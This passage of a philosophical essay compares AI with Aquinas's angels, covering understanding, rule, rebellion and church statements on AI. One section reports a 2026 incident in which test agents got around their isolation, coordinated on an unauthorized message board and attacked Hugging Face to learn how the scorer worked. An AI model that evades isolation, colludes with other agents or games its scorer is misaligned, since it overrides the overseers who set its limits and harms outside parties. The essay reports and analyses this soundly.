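In *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology* (2001), Jude Chua Soo Meng, then at the National University of Singapore, answered the congress version of Kainz's paper and rejected this way of narrowing the gap. Chua used an argument from Aquinas's *On Being and Essence* against the view that only bodily matter gets in the way of understanding. Matter is bodily because of its form, so on this view the form would be the obstacle. But forms are what we understand, so Aquinas concludes that matter of any kind is the obstacle.

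Chua mainly argues that an angel sees a conclusion directly in its principle and knows each lion through its own idea of a lion, while a computer has to work from one to the other in steps. A faster computer only finishes the steps sooner. He calls its processing "Better, faster, but ultimately sequential". He says people who want a higher kind of understanding should seek the gifts of the Holy Spirit and prepare for them through the painful purification that the Spanish mystic John of the Cross described.

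This objection has also been raised against language models. Shanahan points out that a model computes each small piece of text separately, so an engineer could pause it for any length of time between two words without changing its answer.

But humans think in steps too, as Aquinas says repeatedly. Chua allows a few exceptions, such as seeing without inquiry that a thing cannot both be and not be. His argument shows that a computer is not an angel, but it leaves open whether a computer might have a mind of the human kind. It also doesn't limit what such a mind could do. A mathematician who worked through every proof in steps, but a million times faster than her colleagues and without errors, would far surpass them all.

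### Smartness without understanding

Medieval theologians compared humans with angels partly to learn about humans. In *From Angels to Artificial Agents?* (2024), Pim Haselager, who studies cognition and AI at Radboud University in the Netherlands, proposes using AI in the same way. He treats AI, like animals and angels, as a mirror for humans, and thinks we learn most from what AI lacks. He quotes Aquinas's remark that reasoning is to understanding as movement is to rest, or as acquiring is to possessing. Haselager suggests that AI goes through the motions of reasoning without ever understanding what its conclusions are about.

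He calls the two abilities smartness and understanding. Smartness means solving problems, finding patterns and writing convincing text, and understanding means grasping what any of it is about. Chess computers beat the best humans, but winning means nothing to them. He thinks AI has risen sharply in smartness and stayed at zero in understanding.

His evidence comes largely from mistakes made by chatbots and language models. In 2020 he told a chatbot named Kuki that he had lost control over his fingers, and Kuki suggested looking on a hand. That same year, the researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, an early language model, a story about a lawyer with stained trousers and a stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 continued it by having him wear the bathing suit to court.

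Kuki is a poor example, because its programmer wrote most of its replies by hand, and this one reads like a deliberate joke. GPT-3 was a real language model, but it is now very old. Haselager expects such mistakes to become rarer, and cites a 2023 post reporting that GPT-4 had overcome some of those Marcus collected. He argues that the mistakes still reveal how the models work, which he describes as all syntax and statistics with no meaning. But if a foolish answer is evidence against understanding, a sensible answer must be at least some evidence for it, and models now give a great many sensible answers.

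Haselager also tends to treat understanding and feeling as one thing. Aquinas's angels show that a mind can understand without feeling, since an angel has no senses and never feels hunger or fear, yet understands more than any human. If AI lacks what humans share with animals, such as the taste of food, so do angels.

His lesson for humans does not depend on any of this. He points out that we already know wars and extreme inequality are bad, and that being smarter would not make us act on what we know. He also grants that engineers may one day build a machine that understands, because he sees no reason in principle why science could not explain understanding.

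### Jagannathan's argument from the angels

In *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan asks what anything must have to count as intelligent. He had just taught a seminar in which students read Aquinas on the angels and then classic papers on AI. He doubted that current AI was intelligent, but worried that his doubt came from prejudice in favour of creatures like himself. Similarly, someone who defined flight by studying only birds might decide that aeroplanes don't fly because they have no feathers.

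His argument runs as follows:

1. Angels, as Aquinas describes them, are intelligent and have no bodies. A definition of intelligence that includes them therefore can't be biased towards flesh and blood.
2. Humans and angels both grasp the natures of things. We meet individual horses, such as Alexander the Great's Bucephalus, but what we understand is what it is to be a horse.
3. Both also have a will. An intelligent creature directs its own thinking, sets goals for itself and arranges them by what it believes to be good.
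4. A language model does neither. It does not try to grasp the world, because it only recombines what humans have said about it, and it has no purposes of its own.

Jagannathan concludes that language models only imitate intelligence, and compares them to an echo in a cave, which "is not the speech of rocks". He thinks people are easily fooled because they can't see how the models work.

Jagannathan supports this with a passage in which Aquinas denies that angels really speak to humans, because speech is the act of a living body and angels have no such body. When Gabriel tells Mary not to be afraid, he makes speech-like sounds so that she can understand him. Jagannathan sees a similar imitation in what a chatbot writes. The comparison is a good warning against taking fluent speech as proof of a mind, but it doesn't help his case against machines, because Gabriel only imitates speech and yet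 understands far more than Mary does.

The argument therefore depends on the fourth step. The first half of that step is that a model only recombines what humans have said. In *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, presented to the Pontifical Academy of St Thomas Aquinas in June, Pakaluk (2026) similarly claims that artificial intelligence depends on natural intelligence. It does, but dependence alone does not rule out understanding. Jagannathan says in a footnote that angels derive their ideas from God's, and nobody thinks this means angels merely repeat those ideas without understanding them. He could answer that God made horses, so ideas derived from God's reach the horse itself, whereas humans only describe horses. But a student can come to understand volcanoes from other people's descriptions without visiting one. A critic may reply that the student has at least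 felt heat and handled rocks, and a language model has done neither.

The second half, that a model has no purposes of its own, has become harder to defend since 2024. Developers now build AI agents, systems that pursue a task through many steps and adjust when something goes wrong. According to Grinbaum's *The Hermon Moment* (2026), some agents in a 2026 incident weighed their assigned tasks against the needs of other agents, although he cautions that their written reasoning may not show what caused their behaviour. Jagannathan could reply that all the agents' purposes come from the people who trained them, but Anselm's angel also needs God to give it its first will, and that will is still its own. The better reply is that an agent can act as though it ranks its goals without judging any of them good.

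### What better performance can settle

No result could refute that reply, because it is compatible with anything an agent might do. Results have already refuted some other objections. *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural* (2022) contains one objection of each kind. In the testable one, the paper asks whether an AI system, however advanced, would "get" the allusion to the Lord's Prayer in a remark that formal languages are its "daily bread". In late 2026 an ordinary chatbot can easily explain the allusion.

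The paper offers that example only as a preliminary. Its main argument is Aquinas's claim that the human intellect must be immaterial because it can form new universal concepts by abstraction. The concept of a triangle applies to every triangle, whereas an image of a triangle, or any other arrangement of matter, is one particular thing. A computer is entirely material, so on this view it cannot form such a concept. A Thomist can accept that a computer's answers about triangles are correct and still deny that it reached them by understanding.

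Angels make this argument harder to state because, in Aquinas's account, they never abstract. Abstraction is only the human way of getting ideas, so its absence from a machine proves little by itself. Humans and angels both have intellects that are not the act of a body, and the argument has to rely on that premise to exclude machines. A reader who thinks humans understand with their brains will reject the premise, because it would exclude humans too.

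Thomists also have their own reason not to rely on performance. Some recent philosophers have argued from the way humans use language that the human soul is immaterial. Lazzari (2024), in *AI/ML Chatbots' Souls, or Transformers*, considers the awkward consequence that chatbots, which use language well, might also have immaterial souls. The theologian Thomas Marschler avoids this difficulty in Catholic News Agency's *What would Thomas Aquinas make of AI?*. He accepts that machines may surpass humans at solving problems, and uses Aquinas to defend the uniqueness of spiritual consciousness. How well machines perform is therefore not evidence for or against his position.

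Writers who don't start from Aquinas also find that the answer depends on what "mind" means. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), current models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas, because they can generalise systematically and reason through several steps. They still lack the bodies, continuous learning and stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. Haselager's score of zero is therefore too low for functional understanding, though it may be right for experience. Some of these gaps may be temporary, since engineers might add capabilities such as continuous learning.

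*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) proposes that if language models think at all, they think only by association, as the smell of smoke may make someone think of a childhood holiday. One thought brings up another without being a reason for it. Angels don't draw inferences either, but only because they don't need to. If the proposal is right, any thinking language models do ranks below human reasoning, while angelic thinking ranks above it.

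A model's words might also have meaning even if the model doesn't intend anything by them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a theory that words have meaning when whatever produces them relies on a match between its internal states and the world. A language model could meet this condition without intending anything, and the paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them.

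### Does the comparison need a mind?

A defender of the precedent can reply that it doesn't matter what is inside the machine. People had reason to care about angels because angels were said to know and do more than humans, and to intervene in human lives. An artificial system that did the same would put people in much the same position. A chess player who loses to a computer has still lost, even if the computer has no concept of a game. Grinbaum claims only this kind of likeness, which he calls "functional and relational".

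A machine without an intellect could not be an angel in Aquinas's sense. But Maimonides also used the word for mindless powers, which he saw as part of how God governs the world.

To be comparable to an angel, an artificial mind must be able to choose among different ways to reach an end and try another when the first fails. Great power alone is not enough, since a flood is stronger than any human but raises no question about a right to rule. A chatbot that only answers questions has this ability to a small degree, and an agent that works for hours on a task has much more of it.

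With that condition, the reply succeeds for the argument about superior intellect. If truly understanding more than we do gives a mind no right to rule us, then merely performing better gives a machine no such right either. This would hold even for a superintelligence, a hypothetical artificial system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, and whether or not Jagannathan is right about machines.

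The reply works less well for arguments about guilt and service. Aquinas's devil was proud and deserved his punishment, and a good angel is a minister because it is an *intelligent* instrument. A machine with no intellect or will could do terrible harm, but it could not be proud or loyal, and the blame would belong to the people who built and used it. Jagannathan wants to keep the blame on people. He thinks AI's dangers come from a poorly regulated industry, and that stories about machines with apocalyptic powers distract from what the industry's leaders are doing.

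## Applying the doctrines of angelic rule and rebellion to AI

A few writers have used disputes over angelic rule and rebellion to think about the power AI may gain over people. Their pieces are short: a philosophy paper, a newspaper column, a talk, some notes on a website and a blog essay. None of the writers works through the theology as Aquinas or Suárez did, and some of their comparisons depend on versions of it that both men would have rejected.

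### The angels' republic and the agents' message board

Angels cannot read each other's private thoughts, so they need some way to communicate them. Suárez concludes from this, in his treatise on the angels, that they have speech so that they can form "a political community and a republic, so to speak" (Grinbaum's translation). Grinbaum thinks this idea took on a concrete meaning in July 2026.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which OpenAI had meant to isolate AI agents from one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

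Grinbaum calls the social order these agents formed "the Board", to distinguish it from the message board, which only stored messages. The agents agreed on words for claiming a task or calling a halt, and some of them began handing out work. When one agent stopped running, others took over its projects. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." The agents produced the Board through thousands of small exchanges, and it then constrained them as if from above, a loop Grinbaum calls self-transcendence.

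Grinbaum says that the Board had authority, meaning only that agents treated its instructions as reasons to act. He denies that it was legitimate or a person. If authority is a right to be obeyed, the Board had none. It was more like the rebel in Irenaeus's comparison, who controls a province because the inhabitants take him for their king, except that the agents had produced the Board themselves.

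Suárez's republic differs from the Board on this point. In the theology he inherited, God gives angels their ranks, and speech lets them live together in an order that already exists. The agents had no such order, and nobody had put any of them in charge of the others. Suárez therefore supports the claim that minds that talk to each other can form a community, but not that their talk can give anyone a right to command.

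Grinbaum also compares accounts of the incident with the story of the Watchers, who bind themselves by an oath before they sin. The comparison is mainly about how people told the story, since he finds no such oath in the agents' records. The first message on the main board was a request for help, and the conventions came later. Yet within days reporters described a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". Grinbaum calls it a "Hermon moment" when people retell a gradual process as though it had begun with a single founding act, much as Rousseau described political society as beginning with a contract.

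People who retell such events also look for a ringleader. Grinbaum expects them to choose a prominent agent that assigned a lot of work, although it was not the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. The Book of the Watchers offers more support for this than he mentions. Semjaza leads the descent and fears that he alone will be punished for it, but God tells Raphael to ascribe all sin to Azazel.

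Grinbaum cautions that an AI agent is not an angel, and that readers who blame a "rogue AI collective" may pay less attention to the people who designed, deployed and supervised it. His choice of story carries the same risk, because no human made the Watchers of 1 Enoch or set them to work, whereas OpenAI did both with its agents. He partly corrects for this at the end of his paper by saying that anyone who proposes another such experiment owes an explanation to the people it could affect.

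### Building a Gabriel

*Build an Angel, Not a Demigod* is a June 2026 newspaper column by Bill Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It starts with the alignment problem, the difficulty of ensuring that AI systems more capable than humans still act in humans' interests. Drexel thinks engineers should take their goal from theology and aim for an angel, "superior to humans in intelligence and power but sent to serve them", rather than a godlike machine.

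Drexel thinks religious teaching could help engineers build AI models. They might give a model a version of original sin, so that it distrusts its own seemingly kind intentions, or the Hindu idea of dharma, so that it keeps to its duties and does not seek power. He argues that religious commitment does more than secular programmes to get people to give to charity or overcome addiction, and that professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues. He also cites working papers by Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, in which models score higher on moral reasoning after engineers feed them scripture.

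These two pieces of evidence don't fit together well. If ethicists reason expertly about morals but behave no better for it, a machine's higher score in moral reasoning is weak evidence that it will behave well. Religious people also usually have a congregation, habits of worship and a belief that God is watching them, none of which a model gets from reading scripture.

Drexel's suggestion of original sin is an odd fit for the angels in his title, since angels have no Adam to inherit it from. It may suit a language model better, because a model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including the lies and the cruelty, and in this respect is closer to Adam's descendants than to an angel.

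Most Christians have thought that the devil is an angel too, so an engineer who built an angel would still have to worry about which kind it was. Drexel presumably wants one like the angels that chose well and can no longer fall. Theologians thought that the good angels reached this state through their own choice and God's help. If engineers could put a machine in this state directly, they would risk making their own mistakes permanent, because a machine with a slightly wrong goal would hold to it as firmly as the demons hold to theirs.

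Gabriel serves God first and humans second, which is why he could strike Zechariah dumb for doubting him. An AI modelled on Gabriel would need someone to send it, in practice the company that built it. People could reasonably trust the AI only as far as they trusted that company.

### Does intelligence make a mind good?

Micah Redding directs the Christian Transhumanist Association, whose members hope technology will help humans surpass their present limits. In *Playing God*, a talk on theology and AI, Redding (2024) disputes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal, even turning the universe into paperclips. He thinks Catholic and Orthodox Christianity reject this thesis. In their teaching, the three persons of the Trinity share every action. Redding also quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who says that the better a rational will knows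 the good, the more it longs for it. Redding concludes that true intelligence is already aligned with God.

Redding raises the obvious objection, the fallen angels. If Satan stood second only to God and still turned away, great intelligence did not keep him good. Redding answers that Satan is not a superintelligence and is more like a virus or a parasite. He cites the biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who calls Satan "sub-personal", and the critic René Girard, who says Satan has no being of his own. He also cites Dante, whose Satan is trapped in ice that he freezes by beating his wings.

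Redding calls this "a kind of consensus answer" among those who have studied the problem, but the theologians who wrote most about the fall did not give it. Augustine, Anselm, Aquinas and Scotus all thought the devil was a created mind who rebelled, and Aquinas says the demons kept their natural intellects intact. Dante says Satan was once as beautiful as he is now ugly. His present state resulted from his fall, so it cannot explain why he fell. Barth would support Redding better, because he denied that the devil had ever been an angel, but accepting his view means giving up the traditional story.

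Aquinas accepts a narrower version of Redding's claim. He holds that the good angels cannot sin now because they see God as he is, and nobody who sees this could prefer anything else. But God gives them this vision, and they could not have reached it by thinking harder, so greater intelligence would bring a machine no closer to it.

Defining intelligence to exclude any mind with evil goals would make Redding's claim true by definition, but it would not make a clever mind with such goals any safer. Comparing Satan to a virus is not reassuring either, since viruses have killed millions of people without any intelligence.

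The rest of Redding's talk depends less on this claim. He borrows the physicist David Deutsch's idea that beliefs spread either by appealing to people's reason or by disabling it. Redding expects values written directly into an AI to mutate away over a few generations, so he would rather bring AI up in relationships of reason and trust, where better beliefs can spread. This advice is sensible, but in giving it he concedes that an intelligent mind can pick up bad ideas. Good company doesn't guarantee good beliefs either, since the rebel angels had the best possible company and still rebelled.

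### Human rule over every higher being

*Humans to Rule Over All Things*, a page of brief notes from Redding's Christian Transhumanist Association, combines Genesis 1, Psalm 8, Hebrews 2 and 1 Corinthians 15 into a single promise that humans will rule over all things. It takes "all things" literally, to mean everything except God, including angels. According to the notes, the incarnation was necessary so that a human would fulfil this promise.

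Paul's exception for God supports a wide reading of "all things", and Hebrews says that angels will not rule the coming world. But Hebrews also says that human rule has not yet arrived. The promise of it did not protect the letter's first readers from the powers of their day, and it would not protect anyone from a badly designed machine. Hebrews presents human rule as something people receive through Jesus, so it gives no assurance that they can achieve it through engineering.

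The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Angels* suggests that angels may be "a form of Narrow AI", impressive but without "Universal Reach". Narrow AI does one kind of task well, such as playing chess. The suggestion fits the Hasidic angel, which serves God at one fixed level, much better than it fits Aquinas's angel, which knows the whole natural world. If it is correct, humans might outrank angels because angels are narrow. That would weaken the case for human rule over advanced AI, since a superintelligence would not be narrow.

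### Manipulation without a demon

The year after his essay on angels, Jagannathan wrote about demons in *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025). He starts from Aquinas's view that demons can act on a person's imagination, which disturbs him more than their power to move a person's body. A man who acts on a false vision chooses his action, but it is only partly his own because someone else has decided what he sees.

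The sixteenth-century mystic Teresa of Ávila believed that demons constantly attack people. Jagannathan doesn't, but he thinks her picture still shows that human thinking is vulnerable because it depends on the senses and on what other people report. He argues that phones draw people's attention away from their physical surroundings, and AI then fills their searches and classrooms with text that nobody thought through. He compares the resulting loss of agency to possession by a "faux-intelligence" made of poorly digested human thoughts, rather than by a hostile mind.

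This comparison works better than the others because it does not require AI to have a mind or the devil to exist. Like Aquinas's demon, a chatbot can affect only what a person sees, reads or feels, and cannot move anyone's will from within. That limit does little to protect people from being misled, the harm Jagannathan describes.

"Possession" is too strong a word for most of Jagannathan's examples, though. A possessed person in the gospels cannot get rid of the demon at will, as someone can stop using a machine. Aquinas's demons also intend the harm they do, whereas Jagannathan blames the technology on a "money-grab", which is a human motive. He says the alignment problem interests him as a fan of science fiction. He wrote that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it is harder to describe the problem that way now. But his main worry, that people will let machines do their thinking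 for them, would remain even if every machine did exactly what its makers wanted.

### What church statements appeal to

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. It urges people to safeguard a humanity that no machine can replace (LaPresse, 2026). The magazine Palladium calls it a "personalist manifesto", referring to the Catholic philosophy that bases human dignity on each person's capacity to know and love God. Palladium says that, on this view, AI cannot be a moral being however well it behaves, and must remain subject to human political authority.

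This argument about what a person is draws on the image of God and does not depend on Psalm 8's ranking of creatures or a doctrine of angels. According to Palladium, the Pope also recalls the promise in Eden that humans would be like gods. Christians have usually attributed that promise to a fallen angel, but the Pope's warning is about human ambition.

Drexel welcomed the encyclical, but it also contains a caution for him. The Pope says that calling for "the moralization of machines" is not enough, and that people must be able to discuss openly which ethical frameworks the machines follow. An angelic AI would not meet this requirement if a company had designed its conscience in private.

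Palladium also claims that until now no beings "more capable and intelligent" than humans have threatened their power to decide. Few early Christians would have agreed. Justin thought that fallen angels had enslaved the human race, and Athenagoras blamed the disorder of nations on one of them.

In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, comes closer to the old dispute about rule. He argues that AI must remain a tool and never become a master. He would allow companies to develop superintelligence only with proper oversight, a scientific consensus that it is safe and clear public consent. He bases this on human dignity and on the claim that an algorithm cannot have the breath of life, and he mentions neither Psalm 8 nor angels.

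*Image and Artifact*, a Christian statement in twenty-four articles, repeatedly cites Psalm 8 to argue that only humans among earthly creatures bear God's image, that their worth doesn't depend on their usefulness, and that making tools is a lawful part of their dominion. It does not use the psalm's line about humans being lower than the heavenly beings to ask how humans should treat a mind greater than their own. Angels appear only in the article on personhood, which counts them as persons along with humans and the three persons of God, and excludes machines.

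Other Christians draw on the story of the tower of Babel. In Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, published in September 2026, the astrophysicist and minister David Wilkinson says that people since Babel have used technology to find security without God, and the Baptist minister Mike Jackson makes a similar comparison. The story suits a warning about the pride of builders, but it offers less guidance on how to treat what they have built, because the tower cannot give orders.

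Benanti and *Image and Artifact* both deny that machines have minds, which leaves their case against rule by AI vulnerable. Someone who came to believe that a machine did understand might think it had earned a right to govern. The theology of angels would give their case a second argument, because it holds that angels have greater minds than ours but still may not command anyone unless God appoints them.

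### Made by humans and appointed by nobody

AI differs from angels in four ways that affect how much of the theology carries over. Most obviously, humans make it. If Abdiel's argument from the rights of a maker applies to humans and machines at all, it favours the humans. But it is weaker for human makers than for God. Locke denied that a father owns his child by begetting it, because the father does not know how to fashion its parts or give it life. Engineers who train a language model know far more about what they are making than a father does, but they do not fashion each of its parts either.

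Human makers must also take the blame in a way that God does not. Aquinas denied that the devil sinned in the first instant of his existence, because the fault would then have been God's, and he held that God cannot be at fault. A company can be, so by the same reasoning it is to blame if its AI system misbehaves as soon as someone switches it on.

AI also has no commission from God, and every defence of angelic government depends on one, whether the angel rules a nation or guards a single child. *Image and Artifact* teaches that God's providence extends to the rise of every technology, but that does not make a technology his minister. As Boso said of the devil, God may permit something without commanding it. A government could give an AI system an office, such as deciding who receives a benefit. The system's authority would then come from that government and could not exceed the government's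 own. The officials who appointed it would also have to watch for the negligence that Athenagoras saw in the angel of matter.

Engineers can copy and retrain AI, which nobody can do to an angel. On Aquinas's account, each angel chose for itself, and most stayed loyal. Copies of one model share their training, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them, and there may be no loyal majority. But engineers can change a model after it has gone wrong, whereas most medieval theologians thought that the demons were beyond correction. Retraining differs from repentance because someone else makes the change and it need not involve any regret. It is closer to changing a mind's desires from within, which Aquinas thought only God could do. Humans have this power over machines only as long as they can tell that something is wrong and the machines cannot stop them.

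Finally, AI comes under human law, so a court can act against an AI company now. By contrast, the writer of Psalm 82 could only ask God to remove the unjust rulers in heaven, and Paul expected humans to judge angels only in the future. Benanti wants the law to treat AI systems as objects and hold developers, companies and governments responsible for them. *Image and Artifact* adds that "the machine did it" will be no defence before Christ either. Legal accountability works only if courts can find the people responsible and enforce judgments against them, which is harder when a system runs in several countries.

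Lawmakers can also act before anyone builds a superior mind. Evangelicals Now reports that seventy British MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to adopt a bill on superintelligence and to work towards an international ban on developing it. In Rab's story, God asked the angels whether he should make humans, and burned the ones who objected. With superintelligence, humans are the lesser minds, and they can object before the greater ones exist.
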